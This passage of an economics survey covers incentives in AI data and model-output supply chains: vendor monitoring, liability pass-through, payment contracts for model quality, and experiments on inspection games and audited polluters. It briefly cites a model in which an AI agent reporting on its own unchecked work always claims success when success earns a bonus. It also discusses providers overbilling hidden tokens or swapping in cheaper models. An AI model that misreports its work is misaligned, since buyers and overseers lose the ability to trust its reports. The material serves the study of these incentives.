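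Insurance is an obvious remedy, but poor parties have little reason to buy it. Shavell calculates that someone with $30,000 who bought $100,000 of cover would spend 70% of the premium on losses they would never have had to pay. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) considers requiring parties to insure or to hold enough assets before they take part. Asset requirements can shut out small firms whose participation would have been worthwhile. Compulsory insurance tends to increase care if insurers can observe how careful parties are, and to reduce it otherwise. An insurer would have as much trouble as a developer observing how attentive a vendor's workers are.

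### Firms that would rather not know

In the three-party example, the vendor inspects less because it has less to lose from a fault it misses. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, identified another reason for a firm to neglect monitoring. Monitoring deters some wrongdoing, but it also produces evidence of the wrongdoing that remains, which the authorities may obtain and use to penalise the firm.

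Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, give a numerical example. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the government detects each offence with probability 1/5. With monitoring, only three do so, but the probability of detection rises to 1/2. If the firm pays F for each detected offence and monitoring costs M, its expected costs are

without monitoring: 5 × 1/5 × F = F

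with monitoring: 3 × 1/2 × F + M = 1.5F + M.

The firm is better off not monitoring, and a larger fine only widens the gap.

Even if monitoring reduces the firm's total fines, the firm may do too little of it. In a variant of the example, monitoring cuts the number of offences from five to two and raises the detection rate to 1/3. Society avoids three offences, but the firm's expected fines fall only from F to two-thirds of F. If each offence does harm h, a fine of 3h makes the expected fine for one offence equal to the harm with monitoring. Monitoring then saves society 3h but the firm only h. The fine would have to be 9h for the firm to value monitoring as much as society does. A fine that large would push the firm to spend too much on other precautions and produce too little.

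Arlen and Kraakman's solution is to penalize the failure to monitor. If monitoring costs M and the fine is 2M, a firm in the original example that doesn't monitor expects to pay 2M. A firm that does monitor pays only M, the cost of monitoring, and its findings can't be used to fine it. Arlen and Kraakman prefer a combined scheme in which a firm that monitors still pays something for the harm it causes, because otherwise it will expand too much.

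The argument applies to a data vendor that reviews work after delivery and finds gamed tasks in last month's batch. With the numbers from the three-party example and no pass-through, the vendor pays an average of $1 per task if it stays silent and $20 per task if it reports them. A developer that wants such tasks reported has to cut the fine for reported faults by more than 95%. Otherwise the vendor does best to stay silent, or not to review old batches at all.

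A duty to monitor also helps the vendor commit to inspecting. If the developer fines a vendor for missing a promised inspection rate, whether or not any gaming is found, the vendor has a reason to keep inspecting even when nobody games. This works only if the developer can verify the inspections and has chosen a sensible rate. Arlen and Kraakman acknowledge that courts face the same difficulty, especially when monitoring consists of human attention rather than equipment such as cameras.

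American sentencing rules offer a partial test. In 1991, the United States adopted guidelines that reduce criminal fines for firms that run effective compliance programmes, report offences or cooperate with investigators. Arlen (2012) argues in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* that the reductions are too small to outweigh the extra risk of punishment, particularly for large firms whose managers were involved. She cites evidence that crimes at publicly held firms lasted as long after the guidelines as before. This fits her explanation but supports it only indirectly, because firms could have monitored more without shortening the crimes that ended in conviction.

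### Suppliers that answer audits by hiding

A supplier can also respond to a threat of punishment by becoming harder to audit. *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit* (Plambeck and Taylor, 2015) models a supplier that can work to prevent harm, such as a factory fire, or to deceive the buyer's auditor. More audits make both kinds of effort more worthwhile. But the two are substitutes, since a supplier likely to fool the auditor gains little from a safe factory.

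Let h be the probability that hiding succeeds and K(h) the cost of achieving it. More auditing reduces care when

K′(h) > (1 − h) × K″(h).

K′ is the cost of a little more hiding, and K″ is how fast that cost rises. The condition holds when hiding already works well, so 1 − h is small, or when the cost of extra hiding rises slowly. If the cost of hiding is proportional to h², audits backfire once hiding succeeds more than half the time.

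An example with invented numbers shows the turning point. Suppose a supplier earns 100 if it passes an audit and nothing if it fails. It pays 50r² to make its work sound with probability r, and 30h² to hide any fault with probability h. If the buyer audits 20% of the time, the supplier does best with a 14% chance of sound work and a 29% chance of hiding any fault. At an audit rate of 40%, the best choices are 18% and 55%. At 50%, the chance of sound work falls back to 14% while the chance of hiding a fault rises to 71%. At 60%, the supplier puts all its effort into hiding faults and none into sound work.

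A penalty for failing the audit has a similar effect. At an audit rate of 50%, a fine of 20 for failing makes the supplier stop taking care altogether. Cutting its earnings from 100 to 80 raises the chance of sound work from 14% to 18%, because the supplier has less to protect by cheating. The published version of *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit* confirms that reducing a supplier's margin can increase care when the backfiring condition holds. It also finds that publicising bad audits or lending suppliers money can reduce care under that condition, and that penalties for causing harm or deceiving auditors may do the same.

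Plambeck and Taylor add that a buyer might do better by committing in advance to a low level of auditing. In the inspection game, by contrast, a vendor stops gaming by committing to inspect more often than it otherwise would. The results differ because the inspection game leaves out hiding. The advice for a data vendor therefore depends on how easily its workers can disguise what they do. Rewording a chatbot's answer takes little time, so the backfiring condition could well hold for written tasks. It is less likely to hold for tasks workers perform on camera. Plambeck and Taylor offer only anecdotal evidence that the condition is common in manufacturing.

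Their results also cover suppliers that secretly pass an order to unauthorised subcontractors. A worker who gives a task to a chatbot does much the same thing.

Buyers who share a supplier can together put more pressure on it. Caro, Chintapalli and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Supplier Compliance Through Joint and Shared Audits with Collective Penalty*, compare separate audits by two buyers with a joint audit whose cost the buyers split. A supplier that fails the joint audit loses both customers. With prices held fixed, the joint audit increases compliance, raises the buyers' profits and lowers the supplier's. If the buyers audit separately but share their findings and punish together, the benefits are smaller and arise under narrower conditions.

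AI developers that share a data vendor could do the same, although competitors may not want an auditor to see all their projects. Caro and colleagues' model also leaves out deception. In the numerical example above, a supplier with more to lose from an audit hides more, so a collective penalty could make matters worse where hiding is easy.

### Contracting through an intermediary

Even if nobody shirks or hides anything, a developer may lose something by dealing with workers through a vendor. Thereze and Vaidya (2026), in *Delegated Contracting*, study a principal that can't communicate with an agent directly and has to work through a delegate, who offers the agent a menu of contracts. The principal can only restrict which menus the delegate may offer. In a data chain, for instance, a developer might set a minimum wage or limit what a vendor can recover from its workers.

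The delegate and the agent each know something that the principal doesn't. The vendor may know how valuable a batch is, and the worker knows how much effort it takes. The main theorem identifies which rules for turning this private knowledge into outcomes the principal can achieve. The delegate must do best on average by acting on its true information and taking part, given its beliefs about the agent. The agent must do best in every case, even after learning what the delegate knows. Write v for the vendor's information, w for the worker's, Y(v, w) for the resulting contract and u for the worker's payoff. The worker's condition is

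u(Y(v, w), w) ≥ u(Y(v, w′), w) for every v, w and w′,

and the worker must also prefer the contract to no deal for every v. A principal that dealt with both sides directly would need these conditions to hold only on average over v.

The agent's condition is stricter because the delegate's offer can reveal what the delegate knows. Suppose a task costs a worker $10 in time and effort, and a rule pays $16 for valuable batches and $6 for routine ones. If the two are equally likely, the average pay is $11, so a worker accepts if they have to decide before learning which batch is coming. But if a vendor offers $6, the worker learns that the batch is routine and refuses. To get every batch done through the vendor, the principal needs a rule that pays at least $10 each time.

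How much the principal loses from this varies. Thereze and Vaidya show that a seller can use an intermediary without losing any revenue if it controls the resale price and promises to buy back unsold goods. At the other extreme, when two partners jointly own an asset, a principal that has to go through one of them can never get the asset to whichever partner values it more, although a principal that deals with both sometimes can if their shares are similar enough. An organisation whose purchasing division likes to spend too much does best to let it choose freely below a cap on expected spending.

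The theorem covers hidden information, not hidden effort, so gaming causes losses that the theorem doesn't measure. It also assumes the principal can observe and control the contracts between delegate and agent. Developers that don't know what their vendors' workers earn don't meet this condition.

The lower levels of a hierarchy may also collude. Jean Tirole modelled this in 1986 with a principal, a supervisor and an agent. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence about the agent, and can conceal but not fabricate it. As in Strulovici's chain of monitors, the reward for reporting has to match what the agent would pay for silence. Since these rewards are expensive, the principal may do better to put less money at stake for the agent.

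Suppose the developer in the three-party example hires an auditor, who finds a gamed task. If the auditor stays silent, the vendor and the worker together save $20. The pass-through share changes how they split that saving but not its size, so the auditor's reward for reporting must be at least $20 whatever the share. If only the vendor can approach the auditor, and it would have recovered 30% of the fine from the worker, it will pay at most $14 for silence. Pass-through can therefore make a bribe less likely when the worker isn't involved in it. Arlen and Kraakman warn that a firm which hires its own outside monitor can secretly arrange for weak checks or a cover-up, even if the monitor's contract rewards reporting.

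### Safety investment in the output chain

In the output chain, the party at the top may be the one whose work is in question. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancellations. In the main version of the paper's model, only these downstream firms directly bear the cost of accidents, through fines or damage to their reputations.

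The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each firm then negotiates an access fee with the provider, adds safety training of its own and competes for customers. The provider invests even though accidents cost it nothing, because firms will pay more for a safer model.

Firms treat the provider's training as a partial replacement for their own. Suppose each travel agency wants the equivalent of 1,000 of its own training examples. If the provider's work is worth 400 of them, the agency adds 600. If the provider's work is worth 700, the agency adds only 300, and the chatbot is no safer. Safety improves only when the provider's work is worth more than 1,000.

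Tsoy finds that the provider may invest less than would maximise the industry's total profit. Its training benefits every firm, but its fees capture only part of the gain, and because each firm negotiates separately, the firms don't jointly pay it to do more. The firms themselves each invest more than would maximise their combined profits, because they compete and part of what each one gains comes from its rivals.

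An extension makes the provider liable too. If a regulator moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, safety investment and everyone's profits stay the same, because the provider raises its fees to cover the cost. The provider thus passes the penalty down the chain through its price, without any clause that requires it.

Adding new liability does change investment, but not always for the better. In Tsoy's model safety investment rises with

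(1 − a − w) × b,

where w is the cost of running the model, b reflects accident costs that training can reduce, and a covers costs that it can't. Suppose 1 − a − w is 0.8 and b is 0.02, which gives 0.016. New liability that raises b to 0.03 and leaves a alone increases the product to 0.024. If the new liability is mostly for accidents that training can't prevent, it might raise b only to 0.025 and a by 0.3. The product then falls to 0.0125, because the business has become less profitable and each improvement is worth less.

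The model assumes perfect enforcement and covers everyday errors rather than catastrophes. Its finding that the division of liability makes no difference also depends on the provider and the firms being able to pay what they owe and negotiating over the firms' safety training as well as the fee. But in the data chain, a worker's effort is hidden and the worker has little wealth, so how a fine is divided between vendor and worker affects how both behave.

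Firms in Tsoy's model also know how much the provider has invested before they agree on a fee. A firm that can't tell how much safety training a model has had, or even which model is answering its requests, has little reason to pay extra for a safer one, so its provider has little reason to supply one.

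## Theory of buying model outputs: payment when the work is hidden

A firm that sells model outputs chooses which model to run and how much computation to spend on each answer, and the buyer can't see either choice. Research on buying model outputs is mostly about designing payments that make the desired model the seller's most profitable choice, rather than about inspections and penalties.

### What payment per token rewards

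Most providers charge a fixed price per token, a unit of text such as a word or part of a word. If the price exceeds the cost, every extra token adds profit, whether or not it improves the answer. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A provider can produce a quick answer at a cost of $0.25 that is right 70% of the time, or a long one at a cost of $1 that is right 90% of the time. It charges 25% above cost, and the user values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents. A quick answer leaves the user $1.09 better off and earns the provider 6 cents. A long answer leaves the user only $0.55 better off but earns the provider 25 cents, so the provider gives long answers. The user stays because the only competitor is worse. In experiments with small open models, the best possible outcome was worth up to 19% more to users and providers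 together than the market's outcome.

Extra tokens sometimes improve results. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, simulated employees supervising a coding model. Employees told to keep the model working used 21,100 tokens per task, and those told to economise used 9,400. Both groups solved about 48% of tasks, but on hard tasks the longer sessions succeeded 40% of the time and the shorter ones 25%. A buyer that refused to pay for length would lose some good work.

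Buyers often can't see the tokens they pay for. Major providers bill for the reasoning a model writes before its answer but show customers only a summary, according to *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025). A provider could overstate the token count or pad the reasoning with irrelevant text, as *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) points out. Providers could also overcharge for visible text, because the same word can be split into tokens in several ways. If a model produces "Damascus" as two tokens, the provider could bill it as four. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, showed that a provider could overcharge by up to 11.2% on one small model while reporting only plausible splits. This isn't evidence that providers do it. Charging by the character would remove the incentive to misreport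 splits, but longer answers would still cost more.

Neither price gives the seller a reason to run the advertised model. Running a cheaper model increases the seller's profit on every token, and the buyer may blame a poor answer on chance. Statistical tests can sometimes detect the substitution, but a different payment rule could make it unprofitable.

### A payment that makes the better model worth running

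Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, propose paying according to how well each answer scores. If answers can only pass or fail, the cheapest such contract pays for passes and nothing else. Suppose the better model passes with probability p and costs c(H) per task, while the cheaper one passes with probability q and costs c(L). A payment of T per pass makes the better model at least as profitable if

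pT − c(H) ≥ qT − c(L), so T ≥ (c(H) − c(L))/(p − q).

*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) uses figures from a public leaderboard of coding agents. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61% of tasks at a cost of $27.03 per attempted task, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50% at $8.05. For Opus to be at least as profitable for the seller as Sonnet, the payment per solved task must be at least $18.98/0.11, or about $173. At $173, the seller's average profit per attempted task is $78.50 with Opus and $78.45 with Sonnet.

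The buyer pays about $105 per task on average for work that costs the seller $27. It can withhold payment for a failure but can't fine the seller, so limited liability leaves the seller with a large profit. If the buyer accepted Sonnet, $16.10 per solved task would cover the seller's costs. Opus is the more efficient choice whenever a solved task is worth more than about $173, but the buyer gains from insisting on it only above about $884. Between those values, the buyer does better to accept Sonnet.

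Scoring errors raise the payment further. If the buyer's test misjudges 20% of good solutions and 20% of bad ones, the gap between the two pass rates shrinks from 11 points to 6.6, and the payment rises to about $288.

The payment a buyer must offer depends more on the performance gap between the models than on the difficulty of the task. Saig and colleagues calculated contracts for three sizes of the CodeLlama model on two sets of programming problems. The easier set needed higher payments because the largest model's lead was smaller there. Payments rose by about 15% on both sets when the buyer knew only an upper limit on the seller's cost savings.

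### Sharing the value of the work

In a linear contract, the seller receives a fixed share α of the value of its work. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study a seller that chooses both a model and a number of tokens, x. Accuracy rises with more tokens but levels off:

q(x) = M × (1 − e^(−kx)),

where M is the highest accuracy the model can reach and k is how fast it gets there. If each token costs c, measured against the value of one percentage point of accuracy, the seller's profit is αq(x) − cx. The seller adds tokens until one more would cost as much as it earns:

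x = (1/k) × ln(α/τ), where τ = c/(Mk).

If the share is below τ, the seller does no work with that model. Above it, the model earns the seller

M × (α − τ − τ × ln(α/τ)).

Usually the better model has a higher τ, so it becomes profitable at a higher share. But its profit eventually grows faster because its M is higher. The share at which the two profits are equal is the switching threshold, and a seller offered more than this runs the better model. If the profits don't cross before the share reaches 100%, the seller never switches. If the better model has the lower τ, the seller always uses it. Reasoning models use many tokens before they get anything right, and this fixed cost can raise the threshold.

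The buyer keeps the remaining share of the value, 1 − α. If only one model were available, the buyer's best offer would be the square root of τ. With two models, the buyer compares that offer for the cheaper model with the best offer that gets it the better model.

Consider a buyer choosing between two Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, for competition mathematics. On the paper's fitted curves, the buyer's best offer for the smaller model is about 14% of the value, which gets 43% accuracy and leaves the buyer with value equal to 37 points. The seller switches to the larger model when offered about 37%. Accuracy is then 70% and the buyer keeps about 45 points, so the higher offer is better for the buyer. At the switch, token use falls from about 695 per question to 590 while accuracy rises from 47% to 70%, so a buyer that judged effort by token count would think the seller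 had begun to make less effort.

Sreenivas and Larson tested whether a program that learns by trial and error would switch where the theory predicts. In each of 2,000 rounds, it received a random share, chose a model and a token limit, and saw its profit on 16 questions. The results for six pairings of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were:

| Cheaper and better model | Cost per token of the better model, relative to the cheaper | Predicted switching share | Learned switching share |
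|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | 4 times | 37% | 41% |
| DeepSeek R1 1.5B and 7B | 1.5 times | 73% | 82% |
| Gemma 4 E2B and E4B | 1.2 times | 26% | 29% |
| Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 4 E4B | 2 times | 42% | 39% |
| Llama 3.2 1B and DeepSeek R1 1.5B | 1.5 times | Never switches | Always the cheaper |
| DeepSeek R1 1.5B and Gemma 4 E4B | 1.5 times | Always the better | Always the better |

The program also learned thresholds within about 16% of the predictions on a second test, which used questions from many subjects. A buyer's program that learned by trying different shares settled close to the predicted best offer.

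The thresholds don't show what real sellers would demand, because Sreenivas and Larson set the token costs themselves, mostly at levels that would produce a switch. The learning program also used a formula from the theory, although a simpler program gave similar results more slowly. When three large language models made the seller's decisions instead, they chose the better model more often as the share rose, but they switched less sharply and used fewer tokens than would have been most profitable.

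### Paying for a closer look

A good test of quality may cost more than the answer. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) describes contracts in which the buyer starts with a cheap signal, such as the length of an answer, and then decides whether to pay for a detailed inspection. The contract fixes in advance which signals lead to an inspection, what the seller receives without one, and what it receives for each inspection result.

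They calculated such a contract from existing data on 805 prompts. The seller could use GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini or GPT-4o, and an answer was worth $2 to the buyer if people preferred it to one from a reference model. Under the best contract, the buyer inspects only answers of up to 250 characters, paying $0.47 for one that wins the comparison and nothing for one that loses. The buyer pays $0.03 for any longer answer. These payments make GPT-4o the most profitable choice for the seller and leave the buyer with $1.00 per answer, 14% more than the best contract without selective inspection.

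Length is informative here because GPT-4o Mini tends to write longer answers than GPT-4o. But the calculation treats how each model writes as fixed, whereas a real seller could tell the cheaper model to be brief. The buyer would have to recalculate the contract with that option included.

A second study used coding agents, whose work was checked with two tests at first and eight more if it was inspected. When tests were cheap, the best contract called for the eight extra tests if the first two passed. When tests cost more, it called for them if the first two failed, and when they cost more still, it never called for them. If the two rounds of testing are independent, as they were in this study, the best contract needs to include payment for only one combination of results. In general, finding even a roughly optimal contract can be computationally intractable.

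Inspection costs can also use up the buyer's entire gain. Suppose the better model costs $1 to run and produces $2 of value, the cheaper one costs nothing and produces nothing, and only a $1 inspection can tell them apart. The buyer then pays $1 for the work and $1 for the inspection to get $2 of value, so it gains nothing by buying.

In theory, a buyer can save money by inspecting at random. In the Opus example, the buyer could test every task and pay $173 for each solution, or test one in ten and pay $1,730 for each solution it finds. The seller's expected income is the same, and testing costs fall by 90%. Testing even less often, and raising the reward to match, pushes testing costs towards zero, so no contract is the cheapest. This is Becker's argument for rare detection and large fines, with rewards in place of fines. It has similar limits, since the rewards eventually exceed any buyer's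 budget and a cautious seller would refuse the gamble.

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* considers two restrictions, either of which makes a best contract exist again. Under the first, an inspection can only reduce the payment. Under the second, the buyer can't commit to an inspection rate, so it inspects at random only when it is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, as in the inspection game. Random inspection can still save money under either restriction, but less than it could without one.

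### Buyers who can leave at any time

Most customers can cancel a subscription or stop sending requests. Velasevic and colleagues show that contracts that work when their length is fixed can fail when customers can leave.

Suppose a client pays for each solved task and leaves after the first success. The seller receives one payment whichever model it runs, but reaching that success costs on average $27.03/0.61, or about $44, with Opus and $8.05/0.50, or about $16, with Sonnet. The seller therefore prefers Sonnet, however large the payment. A contract under which the client pays only if every task succeeds does not work for a client who leaves after the first failure. That client's last task always fails, so the client never pays and the seller again runs the cheaper model.

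Their solution is a single fixed payment, B, which the seller receives or loses depending on the whole record when the client leaves. Let R be the probability of that record if the seller ran the cheaper model, divided by its probability if the seller ran the promised one. The seller receives B if R is at most 1 and nothing otherwise. In the example, each success multiplies R by 0.50/0.61 and each failure multiplies it by 0.50/0.39, so the seller gets paid if it has solved at least about 55.5% of the tasks.

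For any given rule for leaving, B must be at least

(extra expected cost of the better model)/(increase in the probability of being paid).

If the client leaves after a success, the seller earns the payment only by succeeding on the first task. The better model costs $28.21 more and raises the chance of payment by 11 points, so B must be at least $256. If the client leaves after a failure, the seller must solve two tasks to earn the payment. The better model then costs $53.21 more and raises the chance of payment from 25% to 37%, so B must be at least about $436. The buyer has to set B high enough to cover every leaving rule the contract allows, and allowing longer contracts can raise the minimum further.

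Velasevic and colleagues prove that no contract with a lower maximum payment would work for all those rules. But the contract puts a lot of risk on honest sellers. A seller that always ran Opus would not be paid by 63% of clients who leave after their first failure. The buyer can relax the test so that honest sellers get paid more often, but then B has to rise.

The paper's tests are calculations from leaderboard results on 50 coding tasks, not trials with paying clients. One contract, designed to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 more profitable for the seller than Claude 3.7 Sonnet over at most 25 tasks, also deterred the seller from using any other Claude model on the leaderboard. But in a made-up example, a contract that deterred one cheaper model failed to deter some less accurate models. A version for buyers that don't know the models' success rates compares results with a promised level of quality.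 It protects honest sellers, but setting a large enough payment still requires information about costs and success rates.

### Quality, bargaining power and longer chains

All these contracts need a measure of quality. Sreenivas and Larson do not address how to measure it, and their main model assumes checking is free. An appendix adds a fixed cost per check, which leaves the best share unchanged but can make the deal unprofitable for the buyer. *Adaptive Contracts* allows for costly and noisy checks, but the buyer must know how often each model gets each score. Without any check, payment for results achieves nothing. In the *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) model, an agent that reports on its own unverified work always claims success if success earns any bonus.

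The contracts also assume that sellers maximise their expected profit. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) acknowledges that applying this assumption to AI agents partly conflates them with their providers. The assumption is more plausible for the firm that is paid than for the model that does the work.

Buyers also need enough bargaining power to set the terms. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* notes that providers currently set prices unilaterally, and Velasevic and colleagues suggest that clients might have to coordinate. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) expects charging by use to remain the most practical option for now, because the number of tokens a coding task will need is hard to predict. Payment by results would shift that uncertainty to the seller, which would probably want a higher price in return.

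All four contract designs cover one buyer and one seller. Xu and colleagues add a third party, an employee who decides whether to accept a model's work. The employee and the provider share in the value of verified results, and the employee pays a fine for approving a defect. The expected fine should equal the damage, so if audits catch one defect in ten and each defect does $50 of damage, the fine is $500. The theorem assumes the firm can collect this fine.

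A reseller between the client and the provider makes it more expensive for the client to give the provider good incentives. In the Opus example, if the reseller passes on 80% of what it receives for each solved task, the client has to pay about $216 for the provider to receive $173. If the reseller instead pays the provider by the token, the provider has no financial reason to run Opus, however much the client pays for results.

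## Experiments and field data on people, auditors and factories

The inspection game predicts that if a vendor doubles the penalty for gaming, it will soon inspect half as often and its workers will game as much as before. Social scientists have tested predictions like this in laboratory experiments with real money at stake, and others have studied auditors, factories and government buyers at work. None of these studies involves AI, but the people in them could also gain by cutting corners, and someone else would have to pay to detect it.

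### Thieves and inspectors in the laboratory

In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, Rauhut (2009) tested the paradox of penalties on 196 people. Participants first earned money in a quiz. Half of them then became inspectors, and the other half could steal from one another. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspector could spend 5 points to check one person and received 10 for catching a thief. The penalty for being caught was 6 points in 15 rounds and 25 in the other 15. Partners changed at random every round. Rauhut and Junker also describe the design and analyse the same data.

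With these payoffs, the equilibrium theft rate is 50% whatever the penalty, while the inspection rate should fall from 83% to 20% when the penalty rises. The observed rates below are ranges covering the middle half of the rounds.

| Penalty | Order of rounds | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | Low penalty first | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
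| 25 points | Low penalty first | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| 6 points | High penalty first | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |
| 25 points | High penalty first | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |

The higher penalty reduced theft by about 20 percentage points in both orders and inspection by 10 to 16 percentage points, measured at the midpoint of each range. Inspectors changed their behaviour far less than the equilibrium requires, so theft was profitable on average at the low penalty but not at the high one. At the low penalty, with 55% of people inspected, a thief gained 5 points and lost 3.3 on average. With 40% inspected and a penalty of 25, the average loss was 10.

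A buyer at the end of a chain cares most about undetected cheating. Theft went undetected in about 28% of decisions under the low penalty and 25% under the high one, according to a rough calculation from the same midpoints. Total theft fell by around a third, but undetected theft fell by only about an eighth because inspectors checked less.

Rauhut found that people learn only slowly in inspection games. Rauhut and Junker simulated players who remembered perfectly how often they had met theft or inspection, then added random noise to their choices. Without noise, the rates of theft and inspection swung around their equilibrium values. When noise was added to the whole decision with a weight of about 50%, the simulated rates resembled the real ones. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime because people are imperfect strategists, contrary to the usual view that it works because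 criminals are rational.

The simulation is weaker evidence than the experiment. Rauhut and Junker chose the amount of noise that matched the data, and they acknowledge that the results depend on the kind of noise. Reluctance to steal could also explain why about a third of decisions were honest when theft paid. The explanation matters for AI contractors because a large vendor has records of every inspection and its result. If inspectors in the laboratory checked too often under the high penalty only because they were slow to learn, a vendor with those records might cut inspections further than they did, and the outcome would be closer to what the paradox predicts.

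### Rewards for inspectors and workers

The inspection game also predicts that paying inspectors more for each theft they catch reduces theft without changing the inspection rate. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, tested this on 200 people. Theft fell as predicted, but inspections also rose. As in the earlier experiment, people responded to their own incentives as well as their opponents'.

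These laboratory results make rewarding monitors more attractive to a buyer than penalizing workers. Raising either the reward or the penalty reduced cheating, but the higher penalty also reduced monitoring, while the higher reward increased it. A vendor that rewarded its monitors would have to guard against false accusations, which inspectors in the 2009 experiment could not make.

*Encouraging compliance* (2014) compares fines for inspected people who break a rule with bonuses for those who keep it. In theory, fines reduce violations and bonuses increase them. This is easiest to see when the employer collects the fines and pays the bonuses. In the running example from the one-link game, an inspection costs a vendor 5 cents and saves it $1 if the task turns out to be gamed. If the vendor must also pay a 10-cent bonus whenever it inspects an honest task, inspections pay for themselves only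 when at least 15/110, or about 14%, of tasks are gamed, up from 5% without the bonus. A fine that the vendor keeps lowers that threshold.

In the experiment, fines deterred violations, but bonuses had a much weaker effect than the theory predicts. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues report in *Bankers, beware*, a briefing on the research, that employers and workers together earned 19% more with fines than with bonuses. But the employers got the benefit, and workers earned less than they did without fines.

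Rewards worked better when the same two people kept dealing with each other. In *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (2015), Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues paired an employer with a worker for an uncertain number of rounds. A worker earned 20 points for working, 35 for shirking if the employer didn't inspect, and 15 for shirking if the employer did. In the equilibrium of a single round, employers inspect 75% of the time and workers shirk 75% of the time. In the experiment, employers inspected 70% of the time, but workers shirked only 46% of the time.

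Repeated interaction may explain part of the gap. An employer can stop inspecting a worker who usually works, tolerate an occasional lapse and return to frequent inspections if lapses increase. Nosenzo and colleagues show that this can be an equilibrium if the relationship is likely enough to continue. The high inspection rate suggests that few pairs achieved this.

In other versions, the employer could spend up to 5 points at the end of a round to raise or lower the worker's earnings by three times as much. An employer who cared only about money and played once would never do this. When employers could adjust earnings only after an inspection, shirking fell to 29% with either rewards or sanctions. When they could do so without inspecting, rewards cut shirking to 15%, but sanctions worked no better than when an inspection was required. Employers who had both options relied mainly on rewards.

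The largest reward and the largest sanction each changed the worker's earnings by 15 points, the same amount the worker gained by shirking unseen. But a full reward for uninspected work left the employer with 40 points and the worker with 35, so both had a reason to continue, while a full sanction for uninspected shirking left the employer with 0 and the worker with 20. It also mattered that rewards and sanctions changed the worker's earnings by three times what they cost the employer. When they changed the worker's earnings only by as much as they cost the employer, they made no significant difference.

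Rewards worked without inspection in this game because employers could tell from their own earnings after every round whether the worker had shirked. A data vendor that doesn't inspect a rating usually can't tell whether a person or a chatbot produced it, so it can't reserve its rewards for honest work.

### Auditors paid by the plants they audit

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many heavily polluting plants must submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. A developer that relies on a vendor's own quality reports is in much the same position as this regulator.

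*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment conducted with the regulator. Under the old system, auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification, and an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often skipped some measurements.

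The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions and randomly assigned about half to a reformed system. At these plants, the researchers chose the auditor at random and paid them a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit visit. Auditors knew this could happen but not when.

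In the second year, the fee also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements, though the average stayed at 45,000 rupees per audit. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Repeat measurements at plants under the old system showed that its audit reports were unreliable. For airborne particles, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but only 41% were. Auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where only 19% of the repeat readings fell. A reading in that band shows compliance without looking suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed compliance.

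The reform cut these false reports by about 80%, or 23 percentage points. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants in the reformed system, so the improvement didn't come just from better auditors joining the reform. Some false reporting remained. For airborne particles, 39% of audit readings at the reformed plants were in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

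Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average readings at the reformed plants were 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than at the other plants. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the overall effect to 0.11 standard deviations.

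The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity less than 10% of the time when it found a plant slightly over the limit, but more than 70% of the time when readings were more than ten times the limit. The reform didn't change these penalties but made the regulator more likely to learn a plant's true emissions, so the worst polluters had the strongest reason to cut them.

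Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, but the estimate relies on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution.

### Which part of the reform worked?

Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part of the reform separately. Every plant in the reformed group got the whole package, so the effect of each part can't be isolated, though they do offer some indirect evidence.

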